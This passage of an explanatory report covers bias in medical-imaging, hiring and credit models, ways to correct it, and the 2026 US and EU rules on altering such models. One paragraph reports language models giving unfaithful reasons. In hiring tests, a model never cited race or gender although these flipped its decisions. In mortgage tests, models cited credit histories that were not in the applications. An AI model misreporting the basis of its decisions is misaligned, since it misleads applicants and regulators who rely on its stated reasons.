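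Another way to correct a model is to give it better information. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, had the language model DeepSeek V3 consult web searches and a collection of real cases with experts' lists of likely diagnoses. They changed the patient's race in ten emergency cases and compared the model's ranked diagnoses. With the added information, the average difference between races fell from 0.26 to about 0.17, but not every measure improved. The model had shown no statistically significant differences without that information, so there was little bias to remove in this test.

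### Race in an X-ray

An ordinary image classifier takes no written instructions, and the information about race in an X-ray can't be removed by deleting words. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed how much of this information medical images contain by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest and other X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

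The researchers looked for a simple proxy that could explain these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, barely affected the predictions.

Gichoya and colleagues also could not find a region of the X-ray to cut out that would stop networks from predicting race. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, and networks did better than chance even with images of 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers concluded that this ability would be difficult to control where it is unwanted.

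The X-ray result may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well at other institutions but race poorly, apparently because they had relied on characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups.

A network that can infer race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. But *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and that these gaps were larger than those of radiologists.

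### A correction at another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers can remove such gaps and whether the correction lasts when another hospital uses the model. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a hospital in Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. For each task, they compared how often the networks missed disease across groups defined by age, sex, race, and race and sex together.

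Networks whose internal features contained more information about a group tended to have larger gaps. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the two was 0.71 for race. To reduce the gaps, the researchers tried several changes to the training:

- Some methods gave more weight to groups that were rare or had high error rates.
- Adversarial methods trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's features, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail.

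At the Boston hospital, networks with ordinary training missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. The best corrections closed this gap and kept almost the same AUC.

When the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, networks with smaller gaps between groups in how often they missed disease had larger gaps in calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the disease. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.64 for race and −0.85 for age.

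Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the gap across age groups in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by both race and sex, the correlation was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and trait, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

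A simple sum explains how a correction can be lost:

new gap = old gap + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

Correcting a model in Boston makes the gap in error rates between groups small there, but it doesn't control how much each group's error rate changes at another hospital. One network trained on images from Stanford had no significant gap between women and men there. On the Boston images, it wrongly classed sick women as healthy 3.9 percentage points more often than at Stanford, and sick men 0.8 points more often, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

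The results also suggest choosing the model whose features contain the least information about the group. Networks chosen this way had smaller gaps at new hospitals than those chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal transferred best. A network with less information about a group has less of it to base predictions on, whereas a correction that only balances the errors at one hospital may depend on that hospital's patients and equipment.

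The evidence on race is thinner than these comparisons suggest. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so at most 8 of the 42 combinations behind this advice involve it. Ahsan and Wallace also took their real notes from the Boston hospital and did not test their corrections on notes from anywhere else.

### The threshold for a diagnosis

Later work points to the cut-off above which a model reports a disease as a possible source of error. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used cut-offs chosen on one hospital's X-rays to classify images from Stanford. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and it still usually scored patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) higher than those without it. But the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

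A check for racial gaps could miss such a failure. If a model detects almost no cases in any group, the difference in detection rates between large groups is close to zero. Gemma 2B similarly looked fair in the hiring tests when it rejected every applicant.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) likewise attributes differences between groups to the shared decision threshold. A hospital can reset the threshold without retraining the network if it has enough local X-rays with reliable diagnoses. But Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset and still found differences between groups, so resetting one shared threshold probably isn't enough.

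### Removing race without closing the gap

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, question whether information about race causes the gaps. They trained linear classifiers, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to recognise ten findings on the Boston X-rays, using general-purpose image networks whose own weights they left unchanged. Similar classifiers told Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83 across six networks.

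The researchers then subtracted the part of the activations that a weighted sum could use to predict race, and retrained the classifiers. The AUC for the findings fell by only 0.0015 on average. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to predict from the activations, lowered it by 0.018.

The correction reduced the difference in AUC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values only from 0.071 to 0.070. Also removing information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened the gap to 0.079, because this information was medically useful and losing it affected some groups more than others. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how often and in what form the findings occur in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups.

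This conflicts less with Yang and colleagues than it seems to, because an AUC within one group measures only how well the model ranks that group's patients. Suppose a network subtracts 1 from the log-odds of every Black patient. Their ranking and AUC stay the same. But if the threshold is 0, a sick Black patient whose log-odds should be 0.6 gets −0.4, and the model misses the disease. Removing race could correct this error without changing the AUC gap.

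The correction was also incomplete. A small neural network could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91, higher than the weighted sum's AUC before the edit. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to linear uses of race. If a hospital retrained the whole network, the remaining information could affect its diagnoses again.

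## Rules on altering models used for loans, treatment or hiring

An edit can remove an unwanted effect and still be illegal. For example, an employer could close a gap in interview rates by giving one group a lower cut-off, but American law has prohibited this since 1991. Other rules determine whether a lender must explain the changed model's decisions, whether a medical software company needs new approval, and whether anyone has to check for unwanted effects. Several of these rules changed in 2026.

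### Different cut-offs for different groups

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the ban after state employment offices had ranked job seekers' scores on a federal aptitude test only against those of others of the same race. The ban rules out group-specific thresholds, so an employer can't set the cut-off at 65 for women and 70 for men, even if a model underrates women by five points out of 100.

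The Act does not define an employment test, so a court might decide that a language model's assessment of a résumé isn't one. That ruling would do little to help the employer, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibits treating applicants differently because of their race or sex.

Under the reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer has a stronger legal case if it corrects a model during development than if it does so after seeing whom the model rejected. The Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. But the Court added that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it fairly for everyone.

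Removing a direction from the activations is harder to classify. Moving activations to a midpoint generally shifts the two groups in opposite directions, so a critic could argue that the employer altered each result according to the candidate's race. The employer could answer that it applied one formula to everyone, didn't record anyone's race, and made the decisions depend less on race than before. Congress wrote the 1991 ban with test scores in mind, and the wording doesn't make clear which of them is right.

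### Using race only to train a credit model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. According to the notice explaining the amendments, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a lender that directly considers such a trait when judging an application typically violates the Act. Separate cut-offs for Black and White borrowers are therefore illegal.

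The exception for special purpose credit programmes, which could reserve loans for groups that would otherwise probably not get them, used to be broader. In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged these programmes (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the amended regulation practically ends the programmes for profit-making lenders.

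Pope and Sydnor's method, in which the developer trains the model with the trait and then gives everyone its average value, doesn't use any applicant's own race, but it still carries a legal risk. The amended regulation prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. In the invented co-signer example, the protected group's average lead over others was larger with this method than with dropping the trait and retraining. A challenger could call the difference an intended advantage. The lender could reply that the method gives co-signers the correct weight, and that the retrained model used them as a proxy.

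The lender also has to know or estimate the race of past borrowers to train such a model. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using statistical estimates of applicants' traits to check their compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation because the necessary guidance would be too detailed.

Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, but the ECOA does not allow a negative value for the age of an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as anyone aged 62 or over. These applicants must get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people under 30, 25 to those aged 45 to 61 and 21 to those over 61, the lender has to raise the last figure to at least 25. In an additive model, the lender can do this by editing one curve, and anyone can check the change, but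 a language model that reads an applicant's date of birth has no separate age score to edit.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In Europe, developers may have trouble getting the data they need to find an unwanted effect, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for correcting bias, but only in high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and only for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them.

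The exception applies only if using sensitive data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists safeguards that include access controls, limits on passing the data on and timely deletion. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, adds that the exception applies only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

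Some corrections fit these conditions better than others. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction using short artificial profiles. A developer who does the same may need no sensitive data for the edit itself, and so would struggle to justify using any. Testing the edited model on real applicants might still require some. Pope and Sydnor's method requires data on the sensitive trait only during training, so the developer can delete the data afterwards. Group-specific thresholds require it for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with timely deletion.

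The exception only permits the use of data, so EU equality law still prohibits a bank from treating two applicants differently because of their ethnicity. Developers don't need the exception for gender or age, because the GDPR doesn't class them as sensitive.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet its internal standards. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must also be factors that the system scored. The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which implements the Act, concern other parts of the regulation.

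The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each input with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. An additive model supplies these numbers directly. For an invented applicant, the contributions to the log-odds of repayment might be:

| Input | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
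|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| Monthly debt | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Income | +0.15 | +0.20 | 0.05 |

The lender would name the short credit history first, then the recent applications, then the debt. If an editor deletes the term for recent applications, its shortfall becomes zero and the lender has to stop giving it as a reason. The edit therefore changes both the score and the explanation, as long as the lender also updates any menu from which staff choose reasons. Pair terms make the calculation less clear, because the lender has to decide how to divide a shortfall that comes from, say, debt and income together.

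A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason may not be what caused the decision. In the hiring tests, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, one model often gave the nonspecific reason "Other", and another cited credit histories that the applications did not contain.

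A lender could find the main reasons for a denial by testing the effect of each input, instead of asking for an explanation. For a model with 12 inputs, the lender would run the application once unchanged and then 12 more times, each time replacing one input with a typical value for applicants who narrowly passed. The main reasons would be the inputs whose replacement raised the chance of approval most. The commentary accepts other methods that produce results substantially similar to those of the methods it describes.

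This can fail when either of two weaknesses is enough for a refusal, because fixing only one then changes little. The lender would also have to recheck the method after every change to the prompt, because even an instruction to avoid bias can change how much credit scores matter.

### Approval for a changed model

American lenders and employers generally don't need a regulator's permission to change a model, but makers of medical software often do. Much of the software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the company normally has to submit the device for review again.

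A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make these changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the software's intended use stays the same.

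A plan like this would suit a chest X-ray network whose threshold may fail at a new hospital. The maker could specify in advance how many local X-rays it will use to reset the threshold, and what share of cases the new version must detect in every group before release. Plans help most with routine updates like this and least with unwanted effects discovered later. A plan would not have covered the asthma effect in the pneumonia data, for example, because nobody expected it.

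Some programs that advise doctors don't count as devices. Among other conditions, the program must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. An additive pneumonia model with visible curves is more likely to qualify for this exemption than a neural network.

The EU AI Act has a comparable concept called "substantial modification". A change to a system already on the market counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's obligations, so an employer that edits the activations of a hiring system could become legally responsible for the whole system.

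These requirements do not apply yet. The law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to Orrick, hiring and credit systems on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

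This gives a bank a reason to leave an old credit model alone even after finding an unwanted effect in it. Flattening one curve is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model on a different target, as the care-management score needed, might well count. The definition makes no exception for changes that improve compliance.

### The end of the effects test in federal credit rules

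Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised the "effects test", also known as disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. Lenders therefore had good reason to search for equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups, as Relman Colfax did for Upstart.

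The amended regulation states that the ECOA contains no effects test. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB bases its position on the wording of the Act, which only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws refer to the effects of an action, for example with the words "otherwise adversely affect".

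Opponents reply that the Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case that established such claims. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, in which senators wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Two federal appeals courts have found that the ECOA allows these claims and two others have assumed so, but the CFPB objects that none closely analysed the text.

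Many commenters on the proposal thought the effects test especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that intentional proxies remain illegal, and that liability for effects could burden AI developers and make it harder to expand credit with AI. This doesn't answer the objection, because a model can combine dozens of inputs into a proxy without anyone intending or noticing it, and a ban on intentional proxies doesn't cover that. The agency accepts that the effects of such proxies will no longer create liability under the ECOA and regards this as Congress's choice.

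Courts may still restore the test. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the amendments in a federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A separate suit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn them, according to NCLC.

A victory alone would not bring back federal enforcement. Venable notes that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the amendments took effect. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has done the same.

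The change matters less for mortgages, because disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act. It also remains under many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. A bank that used a language model to assess mortgages could still be liable for effects it did not intend. For student and personal loans, the remaining risk comes mainly from the states. Massachusetts, for instance, pursued the case against Earnest.

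### Hospitals, employers and their software suppliers

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. From May 2025, hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

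The old kidney equation, which had a multiplier for Black patients, is an obvious example of such a tool. The care-management score did not use race, so a hospital would have had to identify it only because it used age and sex. The hospital's search could have missed a version without those two inputs, even if that version still understated how ill Black patients were. The rule prohibits discrimination through any tool, whatever its inputs, but a search based on inputs will not find a tool that predicts the wrong outcome.

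New York City instead requires audits of results. Under a law it began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In the invented career-break example, the model selected 41% of the women and 47% of the men for interviews, so the ratio for women is 41/47 ≈ 0.87. An audit of real applicants would find this gap, which a paired test missed.

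The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the city sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a correction. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not detect an effect of age or disability.

Both are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 the court accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product. In 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

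Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The claims involve disability discrimination and California employment law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd". These rulings decide whether the case can proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

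Who is liable matters for corrections because an employer that rents a model usually can't edit its weights or activations. If only employers were liable, the company that can correct the model would have less reason to do so.

In the EU, the main duty to look for harmful bias falls on providers, who must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct it once the high-risk requirements apply. The wider exception for sensitive data also lets other organisations look for bias but, as Orrick notes, doesn't require them to.

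### Whether the rules favour readable models

The law rarely mentions models that people can read, but such models make several of these rules easier to follow. A lender can read its reasons for refusing a loan directly from the terms of an additive model, check the points it gives older applicants and show a regulator what an edit changed. A doctor can review the basis of a readable model's recommendation, which may exempt the software from FDA approval.

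The rules regulate a model's results and the reasons given for them, but leave the choice of model to the company. None of the rules bans neural networks or boosted trees. Regulation B allows different ways of finding the reasons for a refusal, and New York's auditors can calculate their ratios from the tool's scores or decisions alone.

A readable formula may not be an adequate explanation either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. Earnest's scorecard was readable, but its applicants allegedly still received wrong reasons.

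The reply describes the rules correctly but leaves out how much work it takes to comply. A lender with an additive model can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction, while a lender with a language model has to design a test, run it for each refusal and defend the results.

The 2026 change to Regulation B has the opposite effect because it makes intention decisive. Suppose a lender's staff see that one curve acts as a proxy for race, but keep it because it predicts defaults. A challenger could use this as evidence of intention, although knowing about an effect doesn't mean intending it. If the staff flatten the curve to help the affected group, a note explaining the edit might become evidence that they intended to favor that group. A lender that never tests an unreadable model creates neither kind of evidence, but this won't protect it in mortgage lending, where the Fair Housing Act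 still covers unintended effects.
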